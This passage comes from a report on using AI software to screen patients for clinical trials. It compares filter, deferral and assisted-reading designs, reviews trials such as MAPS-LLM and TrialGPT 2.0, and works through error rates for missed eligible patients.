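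A site could also drop the cut-off and use the score only to set the order in which staff read charts. Staff who ran out of time would still leave the lowest-scoring patients' charts unread, but they would know how many were left and could return to them.

### Settling the clear cases

A filter has to decide on every patient, while software with deferral can also leave a case undecided and pass it to a person. What happens next depends on why the software left the case undecided.

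MSK-MATCH sends a reviewer the cases it cannot resolve, which made up 38.1% of the total in the retrospective test by Rosenthal and colleagues. At 43 seconds per case, a reviewer would need about 27 minutes for the roughly 38 cases referred out of every 100. The average cost was $0.96 per patient-trial pair. The workflow classified 98.6% of patients correctly, with a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.7%. These figures combine automatic and human decisions, so they do not show which produced the errors.

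In the centre's plan for live use, a coordinator uses a web page to verify or correct the model's answers in the referred cases. The treating doctor then receives a summary of all the results before each week's clinic. Without the coordinator, the referred cases would stay open, while the automatic decisions would go straight into the summary.

TrialTriage refers a case to a person when a fact is missing or unclear. In Kern's design, a language model extracts seven facts from a short description of a patient with pancreatic cancer: the diagnosis, age, general fitness and four blood values. Fixed rules then compare these facts with the trial's limits. The model cannot make exceptions to the limits, because it only supplies the facts. The rules accept a patient only if the description shows that the patient meets all seven criteria.

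The investigator receives lists of eligible, ineligible and ambiguous patients by email, along with a request for any missing information. When the investigator replies, the model extracts the new facts and the rules classify the patient again. Finally, the investigator is asked by email to review and approve every classification. Unlike most filters, this process gives a person a list of excluded patients to approve, though that person may not study it.

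If the investigator doesn't answer, the software sends a reminder after 24 hours. After another 24 hours, it emails the investigator that the case needs manual review. Kern has not yet built a way to pass the case directly to a coordinator, so the fallback still depends on the investigator, who has not answered the previous two emails. By then, a patient whose cancer is progressing may have started another treatment.

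Three language models wrote the 90 synthetic cases in the test, and TrialTriage classified all of them correctly in the final run, after a repair to its rules. In the set written by Grok, more than half of the classifications at first disagreed with the answer key, because the rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern discovered this because the test had an answer key, which a hospital screening real patients would not have.

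Kern tested the email exchange on only six cases and played the investigator himself. Four replies supplied the missing facts, and the software reclassified those patients as eligible. The other two contained nothing useful, and the software correctly left those cases open and recommended manual review. All the replies arrived within a day, so the software never sent a reminder. The test also did not include an investigator who answers from memory and gets a value wrong.

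Anna's case would be difficult for a system that defers only when information is missing. The note of a "recent heart attack" is out of date, but nothing is blank, so rules like those in TrialTriage would exclude her without sending a question.

### Questioning patients directly

A chatbot or voice agent can ask a patient about their health and compare the answers with a trial's criteria. It then gives a verdict on eligibility, suggests a trial or offers to put the patient in touch with the site. The patient may be the only person who sees the result.

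*Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies, of which only five developed digital tools such as chatbots, research assistants or telemedicine platforms. One was a chatbot by Chuan and colleagues that used free-text criteria from trial databases to help people with questions about eligibility. It was more than 94% accurate, and users rated it as more usable and interactive than an ordinary website. It relied on language technology older than today's large language models, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what a current system could do.

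Yin and colleagues do not report when staff took over from Chuan's chatbot. In an ordinary trial, staff would have to take over by the consent conversation, but a patient whom the chatbot turns away never reaches it.

A chatbot that questions patients directly can learn in seconds what only they know, such as that Anna takes no supplements except vitamin D. But a poorly worded question can exclude an eligible patient. If the chatbot asks Anna whether she has had a heart attack recently, she may well say yes, because the one she had eight months ago feels recent to her. A coordinator would probably ask for the date. If the chatbot doesn't, it turns her away, and the site has no record that an eligible patient came forward. Staff could catch some of these mistakes by reading rejected patients' conversations, if the software saves them.

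In one of the language-model studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had a model simulate patients' answers to questionnaires. Real patients misremember dates, misunderstand terms and leave things out, and tests with simulated answers would not show how often this happens.

Automatic messages leave more of the conversation to people. Yin and colleagues describe a system by Ma and colleagues that used notifications and referrals from the electronic record to prompt communication between patients and their doctors, and recruitment rose by 10.1%.

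### What researchers mean by "human in the loop"

Researchers who write about recruitment do not keep "human in the loop" for its strict sense, in which a person approves each output first.

Fang and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" to describe a way of training models. They propose models that learn from the corrections coordinators make to the software's reading of eligibility criteria. The coordinators help improve a later version of the software but need not approve anything about a particular patient.

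Kern uses "human in the loop" to mean the person who answers the emails, and suggests judging that person by the speed and quality of the replies. In this role, the investigator supplies missing facts. TrialTriage also includes a request to approve every classification, which fits the strict sense of the phrase, but Kern doesn't use the phrase for that step.

For Leach and colleagues, the human in the loop is an expert who verifies confident matches and resolves ambiguous ones, but does not check the trials the model rejects. Morrison and colleagues call for "human-in-the-loop validation studies", meaning research into whether a tool improves or changes the way people work. Syed and colleagues plan "clinician-in-the-loop dashboards", but so far they describe only a screen, without saying that clinicians could approve or refuse the model's output.

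All these uses are reasonable in context, but a hospital cannot use the phrase to compare products. A vendor could truthfully apply it to a tool that rejects most patients without review, as long as someone answers the tool's questions about the rest.

### How much studies report about the human part

The best recent review of this literature, by Yin and colleagues, records little about what people do. It covers studies published between January 2018 and June 2024 and classifies each tool by whether it worked on past data or in real time, whether it was theoretical or used in a real clinical setting, whether it served recruitment or retention, and what technology it used. It also records details such as the patients, the data sources and the model's performance. None of the listed fields covers who reviewed the output, what that person could change or how often they disagreed with it. A tool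 that marks passages for a coordinator could therefore have the same entry as one that discards most patients before anyone sees them.

The underlying studies may have had little to record. In the review, 77% of the studies were retrospective, and only 45.2% applied the tool to actual trials. A study of past records can include human reviewers, as the MSK-MATCH test did, but it cannot show how busy staff will use the tool in a clinic.

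Most screening studies use people's decisions to judge the model, usually counting it as correct when it agrees with manual review or another clinical standard. Measured this way, the screening tools had a combined sensitivity of 91% (95% confidence interval 84% to 95%) and a combined specificity of 74% (33% to 94%). Results differed so widely between studies that these averages are only a rough description. Only 40% of screening studies reported sensitivity, though it was the most commonly reported measure. In the rest, readers cannot easily tell how many eligible patients the tool missed.

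Yin and colleagues used ChatGPT to score titles and abstracts for relevance in their own review. They state that the scores only set the order of reading, that people checked all the results by hand, and that at least two reviewers assessed each study. The model therefore could not exclude a study by itself. Few descriptions of recruitment tools are as clear about whether the model can exclude a patient.

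Newer work with language models has a similar gap. Of the 31 studies Morrison and colleagues reviewed, 16 used synthetic data, 14 used real patient data and one used both. Only two, including the RECTIFIER study, drew on ongoing randomised trials. *Natural Language Processing in Clinical Research Recruitment*, a review of 47 articles, found that researchers concentrated on accuracy and efficiency and paid little attention to ethics. The experts interviewed for that review wanted more analysis of how the tools work in practice.

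Even studies that describe a shared workflow often test its parts separately. Syed and colleagues designed a filter whose output staff would review, but compared the filter and a human screener independently with the experts' answers. Kern similarly compared TrialTriage with five reviewers who never used it. These comparisons show whether the model or the person is more accurate alone, but not whether a coordinator who receives the model's list would correct its mistakes, accept them or add new ones.

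Two reporting guidelines recommend reporting more. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early tests of AI decision support in live care. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its checklist. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* explains them.

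| What readers need to know | DECIDE-AI | CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the tool? | The users, how researchers recruited them and what training they had | The intended users and the expertise they needed to handle the input data |
| How did an output become a decision? | How users reached the final decision, and who made it | How the outputs contributed to decisions |
| Did people follow the tool? | How often users agreed with it, why they departed from it and whether it changed their minds | No item |
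| What went wrong? | Errors, their apparent causes and whether anyone could correct them | An analysis of errors, or a reason for not doing one |

The missing item in CONSORT-AI matters because a trial report can describe a careful review step without stating whether the review ever changed a result. If a coordinator accepted all of a tool's suggestions, readers would need to know that, whether the tool was excellent or nobody was checking.

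Many recruitment studies also fall outside both guidelines. DECIDE-AI covers live use, which excludes most retrospective work. CONSORT-AI covers trials in which AI is part of the treatment or procedure being tested. If a trial of a diabetes drug uses AI only to find participants, CONSORT-AI would not require the investigators to explain how the software chose patients or who checked the ones it rejected.

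A checklist also depends on authors using it. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues applied DECIDE-AI to 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease. The studies reported 84.7% of the general items, such as objectives and funding, but only 30.3% of the AI-specific items, and none cited the guideline. Ten of the 19 had appeared by the end of the month in which DECIDE-AI came out, so the low score mostly reflects what researchers choose to report without being asked to follow the guideline. A 2026 review of cancer radiotherapy, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, argues that researchers should document from the start, before they have established a model's accuracy, how clinicians review, override or act on its recommendations. In recruitment, that would mean counting how many of the model's verdicts staff saw, how many they changed, and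 how many patients nobody reviewed.

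## What happens to accuracy, time and enrolment when people and models screen together?

Three randomised trials and an evaluation of TrialGPT 2.0 have tested recruitment software together with the people who use it. Enrolment almost doubled in one trial but hardly changed in another that had more than four times as many patients. Assisted staff were more accurate in one study and faster in another, but none of the four studies measured accuracy, staff time and enrolment together.

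### A filter in live use

After testing RECTIFIER's accuracy on past records, the Boston team used the program in live recruitment for a heart failure trial, in a randomised study called MAPS-LLM, which *JAMA* published in 2025. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, the researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening. In the manual group, study staff read the charts and decided who met the criteria. In the AI-assisted group, RECTIFIER screened the records first, and staff then briefly reviewed only the charts it had passed.

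Patient navigators telephoned the eligible patients in both groups to ask whether they would take part. The navigators did not know which method had selected a patient, so they could not try harder with one group than with the other.

| | Manual screening | AI-assisted screening |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 284 (12.7%) | 458 (20.4%) |
| Enrolled | 19 (0.9%) | 35 (1.6%) |
| Enrolled per 100 found eligible | 6.7 | 7.6 |

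The main outcome was the time until a patient was declared eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 1.78, which means roughly that, at any point in the study, patients in the AI-assisted group were declared eligible at 1.78 times the rate of those in the manual group.

Random assignment should have put about the same number of eligible patients in each group. If all 458 really were eligible, staff in the manual group either overlooked about 170 people or did not reach their charts in time. The counts don't show which happened, because screening ran for a set period and the trial compared the two groups with each other, not with an expert's verdict on each patient. They also don't show how many eligible patients RECTIFIER rejected.

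The extra patients seem to have been suitable, because the share of RECTIFIER's list that enrolled was slightly higher than in the manual group. If RECTIFIER had mainly added people who did not belong in the trial, a smaller share would probably have enrolled, as happened when Liu, Gong and colleagues relaxed their software's criteria for breast cancer trials.

Only 54 people enrolled altogether, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A rough calculation from the counts gives a ratio of 1.8 (95% confidence interval from just above 1 to about 3.2). The researchers found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the patients enrolled by the two methods, but with so few people they could have detected only large differences.

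Ozan Unlu, the lead author, said that AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to complete enrolment. That would be true only for trials delayed by unread charts. According to *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy*, the heart failure trial compares two ways of improving patients' use of recommended heart failure drugs through remote care. One begins with three months of education, and the other starts education and remote treatment together. The trial was easier to join than many others because patients do not have to accept an experimental drug, yet more than nine in ten of those found eligible did not enrol.

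The Accelerator for Clinical Transformation, a Mass General Brigham group where both senior authors hold posts, funded the study. Three of the researchers, including Unlu, reported that they had recently acquired equity in the company AIwithCare.

### Help with reading cancer charts

Staff did far more of the work in the randomised trial of assisted reading in lung and bowel cancer, where they reviewed every chart with or without the software's answers. The charts came from past patients, so the trial could not affect anyone's enrolment. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the researchers compared staff alone, AI alone and staff with AI on hundreds of real records. Staff with AI were the most accurate, followed by staff alone and then AI alone.

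Researchers use the term complementarity for this result, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of human-AI teams in healthcare, in which AI usually improved clinicians' performance, but the team outperformed both the clinician and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Assisted reading is closer to the first arrangement, and RECTIFIER's filter to the second.

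*How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, by Parikh, who co-led the trial, reports that AI assistance raised accuracy modestly, from 71% to 76%, so assisted staff still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Accuracy rose more, from 81% to 91%, for biomarkers, the molecular features of a tumour that many cancer trials require. However, the software made staff less accurate on patients' general fitness. Parikh reports that reviewers sometimes followed the AI when it was wrong and sometimes distrusted it when it was right.

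He estimates that the improvement could let a busy cancer centre screen 10 to 20 more patients each week and offer a trial to at least one more patient a day. The study measured answers about eligibility criteria and did not test this estimate. A better answer leads to an offer only if the patient meets all the other criteria and the trial still has a place.

Review took about 37 minutes per chart with or without the software. Parikh says this is because staff stopped searching for information and spent the time carefully checking what the AI had found. He suggests this checking may protect against relying too much on the AI.

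Earlier accounts of the trial gave a different impression. The researchers presented interim results in 2024 under the title *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*. They had designed a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not meaningfully worse than the old one, and had chosen the sample size to answer the question about time. Clinical Trials Arena repeated an announcement by Mendel.ai, the software's maker, that prescreening had become "more accurate and quicker".

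That impression persists in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues as matching the accuracy of manual review while greatly reducing the time. Guido is one of Parikh's co-authors, and the description appears to refer to an earlier report of the same trial. The final results showed better accuracy but no significant time saving. They deserve more weight than the interim results because they include all the data.

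Mendel.ai funded the trial. Winship says the company had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or interpretation, but Clinical Trials Arena says the company conducted the trial with the University of Pennsylvania. The charts came from a single cancer centre.

### Sorting trials with TrialGPT 2.0

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that the first version of TrialGPT, developed by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), judged individual criteria with 87.3% accuracy and cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study. It adds that nobody has yet shown such gains in routine work at trial sites.

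In TrialGPT 2.0, each site sets its priorities in a matching policy, which might favour treatment trials over trials of diagnostic tests. The model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, compares the patient with each trial and gives a fit score from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 mean "highly recommended", scores from 80 to 90 mean "possible match", and lower scores mean "low fit". If the record lacks a fact that staff could usually obtain during screening, the software lowers a separate confidence score instead of ruling the patient out.

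*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* reports a timed test with 100 past cases from the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH. The institute had nine candidate trials, which made 900 patient-trial pairs. Two clinicians each sorted all the pairs as eligible, ineligible for now or definitely ineligible. One had the software's help for the first 50 cases and worked alone on the other 50, while the other did the reverse. This counterbalanced design prevented a naturally fast or careful clinician from making one method look better.

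| | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference answers | 89.0% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Definitely ineligible pairs labelled eligible | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Eligible pairs labelled definitely ineligible | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Average decision time per patient | Not applicable | 129.8 seconds | 58.4 seconds |

Help from the software made no difference to overall agreement, but severe errors fell from 16 to five. Cases where clinicians wrongly accepted a patient fell from 14 to one, while cases where they wrongly excluded an eligible patient from a trial rose from two to four. Those last numbers are too small to show that the software caused the increase, but there is no sign that it helped clinicians miss fewer eligible patients.

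The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because a screener who rejected everyone would have agreed with the reference answer 80% of the time. That answer was "definitely ineligible" in 723 of the 900 pairs. The software did worst on the uncertain middle category, where it labelled only 27 of 59 pairs correctly.

The reference answers also favoured the clinicians. A third clinician had labelled all the pairs before the experiment, without seeing the software's output. When all three clinicians agreed, their label became the reference answer, so the two in the test were correct by definition, while the software could still be wrong. A fourth clinician settled the remaining pairs. Part of the five-point gap between clinicians and AI comes from this method. The comparison between assisted and unassisted clinicians is fairer because both sets of labels helped determine the reference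 answers in the same way.

The 55% time saving covers only the decisions about the nine trials. It excludes the time clinicians spent reading each patient's notes, which averaged 325 words. If reading them takes 90 seconds, the whole task falls from about 220 seconds to 148, a saving of about a third. These were also tidy referral notes, much shorter than the hospital records that Parikh's reviewers read.

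At four other sites, clinicians judged up to ten trials that the software had rated highly for each of 188 past cases. In 91% of cases, they would have recommended at least one of these trials to the patient. They did not judge the trials the software rated lower, so this figure cannot show how many suitable trials the software missed.

NIH investigators wrote 126 cases describing invented patients, each meant to fit one particular trial out of 1,373. TrialGPT 2.0 ranked the intended trial in its top ten in 70% of cases, averaged across the institutes that contributed them. The figure was 54% for the first version and 43% for ChatGPT running GPT-5.5. A clinician who looked only at TrialGPT 2.0's top ten would have missed the intended trial in about three cases in ten, though other trials on the list might also have suited the patient.

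### Six months at a tumour board

The same team tested TrialGPT 2.0 on live cases at the University of Illinois Cancer Center. Between February and July 2026, the centre's precision oncology tumour board, which looks for treatments suited to a cancer's molecular features, reviewed 27 cases. Clinicians searched for trials as usual while the software searched separately, using the same case information. The board then considered both lists and chose its final recommendations.

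The board chose 54 trials. The software alone had found 37 of them, the usual search alone had found nine, and both had found the other eight. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21. Using both searches avoids the main weakness of a filter, because a trial that the software overlooked could still reach the board through the clinicians' own search.

It also created work, because the software suggested 339 trials, about 13 per patient, and the board recommended 45 of them. The patient was ineligible for only 12. For the other 282, the patient seemed eligible but the board did not recommend the trial. In some cases the patient was too frail for intensive treatment, or standard treatment was a better choice. In others the evidence behind the biomarker was weak, or the doctors had asked the board about diagnosis. A tool judged only on eligibility would have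 scored well on these 282 suggestions, but they were of little use to the board.

In three cases, all the final recommendations came from the clinicians' search. The software had applied the criteria too literally:

- One trial was for patients whose lung cancer had not yet been treated, and the record showed earlier chemotherapy. Doctors had given it when they mistook the lung tumours for the spread of another cancer, so the lung cancer itself was effectively untreated.
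- Another trial required the cancer to have progressed on a particular drug, with no other treatment since. The patient had received one in between.
- In the third case, the software gave relevant trials a low rank because the patient was in poor general health and had advanced dementia.

The first case is a clear failure to understand the patient's history. The other two are less clear because the board kept the trials only as reasonable options to discuss. Formal screening might still have excluded the patient for the reason the software gave, but the study did not follow patients that far.

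For the same reason, the 37 extra recommendations cannot be counted as extra participants. The researchers did not record whether anyone told the patients about the trials, or whether any patient consented or enrolled. They also did not compare the results with a second human search. The usual search had found nothing suitable in 16 of the 27 cases, so a second clinician with enough time might also have added many trials. The NIH supported the work, and the researchers declared no competing interests.

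### When the message goes to the oncologist

An eligible patient can join a trial only if someone tells them about it. MAPS-LLM had navigators for this. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025) tested a system at Boston's Dana-Farber Cancer Institute that notified the patient's oncologist and let the oncologist decide what to do next.

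Dana-Farber already had MatchMiner, a program that matches the genetic changes in a tumour to trials. A match is usually of little use until the patient needs a new treatment. The team therefore added two AI models that read new scan reports every day. One estimated whether the cancer was progressing, and the other whether the patient would start a new treatment within 30 days. If both estimates were high enough, the oncologist received an email listing the matching trials, usually two to three days after the scan.

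The researchers randomly assigned 20,707 patients, two-thirds to the email system and one-third to a control group without emails. They divided the email group in two. The system emailed one half automatically. For the other half, a research assistant first checked each patient's record and withheld the email if there was a common reason for ineligibility. Comparing the two halves directly tested whether human review improved the result.

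The assistant withheld 269 of 1,158 emails (23%), most often because of uncontrolled brain metastases or a lack of measurable disease. In 46 cases the AI had been wrong. Enrolment was similar with and without this checking.

The emails themselves also made no clear difference. In the email group, 2.20% of patients enrolled in a treatment trial, compared with 2.03% of the control group (difference 0.18 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.58). This comparison could obscure a benefit, because the emails concerned only 1,102 patients and there was never a reason to send one about most of the others. But among the 2,127 patients in both groups whom the software identified as ready for a trial, enrolment was 18.05% with emails and 18.50% without (confidence interval for the difference −4.01 to 3.02 points), so a large benefit is unlikely even for the patients the system was meant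 to help.

In one more favourable result, 27.5% of the email-group patients who started a new treatment consented to a trial, compared with 23.3% in the control group. But enrolment among these patients did not differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the chance that one would look positive by luck.

Oncologists who replied mostly thought the emails were well timed. In 71% of the 254 survey replies, they agreed that the patient was likely to change treatment soon, and in another 11% the patient had already done so. They answered only about 12% of the emails, and doctors who found the messages useless may have been less likely to reply. At the chosen threshold, the software detected only 52% of the scan reports that were followed by a new treatment, and 35% of the reports it flagged were followed by one.

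Mazor and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Specialists at a large research hospital probably knew many of the trials already. The software also considered only genetics and disease state, while trials have many other criteria. The missing criteria had been a problem in an earlier pilot. In a talk described in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence-Detected Cancer Progression* (2025), Kenneth Kehl, the trial's senior author, said that a nurse's review had found most of the flagged patients ineligible. Most of the eligible patients were not referred, and only six patients enrolled in nine months.

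Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), who run trials and build matching software at a cancer centre in Jerusalem, argue in *From matching to facilitation* that matching is now accurate enough and that the main obstacles come later. A consent discussion takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Patients may not want the extra travel and tests, or may prefer a treatment whose effects are known. Yaacov and colleagues want software to show trials beside the standard treatments while the doctor is choosing, prepare the referral and record why patients decline.

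These obstacles are real, but the Dana-Farber trial is weak evidence that matching is good enough. Its software did not check most eligibility criteria, and the assistant's review shows that many of its matches were poor. MAPS-LLM is evidence that matching is not good enough, since enrolment rose after a change in screening alone. The most likely explanation for the different results is what happened after the match. In MAPS-LLM, staff confirmed that each patient was eligible and a navigator's job was to call the patient, whereas at Dana-Farber a busy oncologist received an email. The two studies also differed in disease, type of trial and software, so this explanation is an inference.

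Kehl is now running a larger trial with better matching. Veeva's copy of the registry entry lists 70,000 participants. Oncologists in both groups can look up trials in MatchMiner-AI, a newer program, and those in one group also receive a ranked list by email when a patient's cancer progresses. The comparison will show whether the emails add anything beyond access to the program.

### Why the studies disagree about time

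| Study and arrangement | Human work left | Accuracy | Time | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS-LLM: filter | Brief review of patients who pass, then phone calls | Not measured against an expert; 458 found eligible, against 284 | Eligible patients found at 1.78 times the rate | 35, against 19 |
| Parikh's trial: assisted reading | Review of every chart and of the AI's answers | 76%, against 71% | About 37 minutes per chart in both groups | Not measured |
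| TrialGPT 2.0, timed test: assisted sorting | Reading the notes and judging nine trials | 94.0% agreement, against 94.2% | 58.4 seconds per patient, against 129.8, without reading the notes | Not measured |
| TrialGPT 2.0, tumour board: ranked trials beside the usual search | The usual search, plus a judgement on 339 suggestions | Board recommended 45 of the 339 | Not measured | Not measured; patients with a recommended trial rose from 11 to 21 |
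| Dana-Farber: emails to oncologists | Deciding whether to raise a trial; for half the email group, a check before sending | Doctors called the timing right or late in 83% of replies | Not measured | 2.20%, against 2.03% |

The figures for time measure different things. Parikh's team recorded how long staff spent on a whole chart. The NIH team recorded only how long clinicians took to decide once they knew the case. MAPS-LLM measured how soon patients became eligible for a call, which can improve even if staff work as many hours. Press reports sometimes give only the computer's time, which leaves out the time staff would still need to check the patients it lists. In The ASCO Post's *LLM Tool Significantly Reduces Participant Screening Burdens, Improves Enrollment*, for example, a physician says that a program called Synapsis AI listed about 30 eligible patients "within seconds" for a trial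 in a rare blood cancer.

The studies also differ in how much checking reviewers did. Reviewers using MSK-MATCH needed less than a minute per case because they only checked a completed form against the passages it cited. Parikh's reviewers also received answers from software, but they apparently went back to the chart to verify them, which took as long as finding the answers on their own.

A filter saves time by reducing the number of charts staff open. Each group in MAPS-LLM had about 2,240 patients. If RECTIFIER passed 500 of them, staff would have opened fewer than a quarter of the charts in their group, which would have reduced their work even if each review took as long as before. In Parikh's trial, staff opened every chart, so the software could save time only by making each review shorter.

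## Which errors can human review catch, and which stay hidden?

Human review can catch a patient the software wrongly flags, because the coordinator, the consent conversation, formal screening and the investigator can each still prevent the enrolment. None of those checks takes place for a patient it wrongly discards, so the error stays hidden because staff never open the chart.

### What each error costs

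Most wrong flags waste only the time it takes to read a chart. Far more time and money is wasted when a patient passes prescreening by mistake and then fails formal screening. Kern cites figures of $25,000 and up to 8.5 hours of staff time for one such failure.

If every check fails, an ineligible patient enters the trial. This is a protocol deviation, a departure from the trial's approved plan, and it can be dangerous because many exclusion criteria exist to protect patients. Syed and colleagues describe the three people their San Antonio filter wrongly flagged. Two had Lewy body disease, which the software misclassified as psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. The third had recently had a flare-up of heart disease, which the protocol excluded for safety.

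The later checks are weaker than one might expect from how many there are. Formal screening can repeat a blood test, but it cannot directly verify when a past event happened. The investigator can date Anna's heart attack only from the records and her memory, so a wrong date could go unnoticed at every step.

When an eligible patient is missed, the trial loses a participant and the patient may lose access to a treatment. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which presents the eligibility program VERDICT, notes that the trial may be the patient's only remaining option and that the harm is largely invisible. The size of the harm is also hard to estimate. In the pancreatic cancer study by Claessens and colleagues, patients who had joined a trial lived a median of 14 months, compared with seven months for the others. However, the study had only 85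 patients, the difference was not statistically significant, and people who join trials may be healthier to begin with.

Some missed patients get another chance to be considered, for instance when another doctor refers them or the software processes a newer note. Manual screening also misses people without anyone noticing, so a filter that misses some patients may still miss fewer than the manual screening it replaces. *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening* states that 70% of eligible cancer patients do not receive an offer to take part in a trial.

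### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that a hospital group runs a filter on the records of 10,000 patients, 400 of whom are eligible for a trial. The filter has a sensitivity of 0.91, the pooled estimate of Yin and colleagues, and an assumed specificity of 0.90.

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 364 | 960 | 1,324 |
| Discarded | 36 | 8,640 | 8,676 |
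| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Staff then read the 1,324 flagged charts with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. They remove 941 of the 960 wrong flags and let 19 through. They also reject about 18 of the 364 eligible patients, so 346 of the original 400 go forward.

Human review removed 98% of the wrong flags but raised the number of missed patients from 36 to 54. Reviewers who can only remove names from a list cannot raise its sensitivity. The model flags 91% of eligible patients and reviewers keep 95% of those, so the sensitivity of the whole process is 0.91 × 0.95, or about 0.86. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* argues for judging the whole workflow instead of the model alone. A hospital that quoted only the model's 91% would overstate how many eligible patients it finds.

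Real reviewers may do much worse than 0.95. In San Antonio, the human screener found only four of the 11 eligible patients, a sensitivity of 36.4%, and passed one person who was ineligible. Syed and colleagues attribute this to reviewers being short of time and tending to exclude borderline cases. Eleven patients are too few for a precise figure (the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.2% to 64.6%). But at 36.4%, staff in the example would reject 232 of the 364 eligible patients the software found, many times more than the software missed.

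The estimate of reviewers' specificity may also be too high. A copied phrase that caused the software to flag a patient wrongly can also mislead a reviewer, and reviewers may be swayed by the software's output. If they removed only 90% of the wrong flags, 96 ineligible patients would go forward instead of 19.

The filter's figures are uncertain as well. Ni, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the efficiency of trial-patient matching*, measured a specificity of 89.9% for a program that matched children with cancer to trials, so 90% is achievable. But the pooled specificity in Yin's review is only 74%, which would leave staff with 2,860 charts to read. The confidence interval for the pooled sensitivity is 84% to 95%, so the software could miss between 20 and 64 patients. Yin and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which could have inflated the pooled results.

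A model's average performance may not hold for a particular trial. In the Erlangen test by Krückel and colleagues, ChatGPT missed most of the eligible patients for protocol C but found the only one for protocol E.

### Reading every chart, or only the doubtful ones

The hospital group could instead have staff read all 10,000 charts, or use software that decides the clear cases and defers the rest. With deferral, the total error rate is

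$$E = c \cdot e_{\text{auto}} + (1-c) \cdot e_{\text{human}}$$

where $c$ is the share of cases that the software decides, $e_{\text{auto}}$ is its error rate on those cases, and $e_{\text{human}}$ is the staff's error rate on the others.

Suppose the software excludes 7,800 patients outright, eight of whom are eligible, and accepts 200, four of whom are ineligible. It decides 80% of the cases, with an error rate of 0.15%. Staff read the other 2,000 charts, which include 196 eligible patients. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, they miss about 10 and wrongly pass about 36, an error rate of 2.3%. The formula gives an overall error rate of 0.8 × 0.15% + 0.2 × 2.3%, or about 0.58%, which is 58 errors in 10,000 cases.

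| | Every chart | Filter, then review | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts that staff read | 10,000 | 1,324 | 2,000 |
| Staff time at 20 minutes per chart | 3,333 hours | 441 hours | 667 hours |
| Missed patients | 20 | 54 | 18 |
| Missed patients whose charts nobody opened | 0 | 36 | 8 |
| Ineligible patients passed | 192 | 19 | 40 |
| All errors | 212 | 73 | 58 |

Total error is a poor guide here because it counts a missed patient and a wrong flag equally. Reading every chart produces almost three times as many errors as the filter but misses far fewer patients. A site should therefore calculate the formula separately for eligible patients, with $c$ as the share of those patients whose cases the software decides.

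Deferral looks best in the table partly because of the numbers chosen for it. It misses slightly fewer patients than full reading because staff don't review the 196 eligible people whom the software accepts, so they can't wrongly reject them. The deferred cases are also the difficult ones, so staff would probably do worse on them than on an average chart. If staff found only 80% of the eligible patients among the deferred cases, the total missed would rise from 18 to 47.

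The formula also gives upper limits on the error rates of the software and the reviewers when a study reports only the total error. MSK-MATCH settled 61.9% of cases by itself, and the total error was 1.4%, so the error rate was at most 2.3% on the cases the software settled and at most 3.7% on those the reviewers settled.

Few sites can spare 3,333 hours to read every chart for one trial. In the 441 hours that review takes with the filter, staff without it could read 1,324 random charts. Those charts would contain about 53 eligible patients, and staff would find 50 of them, compared with 346 when they use the filter. This is the best argument for filtering, even though staff never see the charts of 36 eligible patients.

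In MAPS-LLM, the heart failure study, staff had the same number of screening hours each week for the manual group and the AI group, according to Blood's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials* (2025). In his slides, the eligibility rate among non-Hispanic patients, who made up about 95% of the study, was 21.7% with manual screening and 21.9% with AI. But staff found only 12.7% of everyone assigned to the manual group eligible, compared with 20.4% of everyone assigned to the AI group. The most likely explanation is that the first two rates cover only patients whose screening was complete, and that manual screeners ran out of time before they reached many of the others.

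### How a cut-off hides patients

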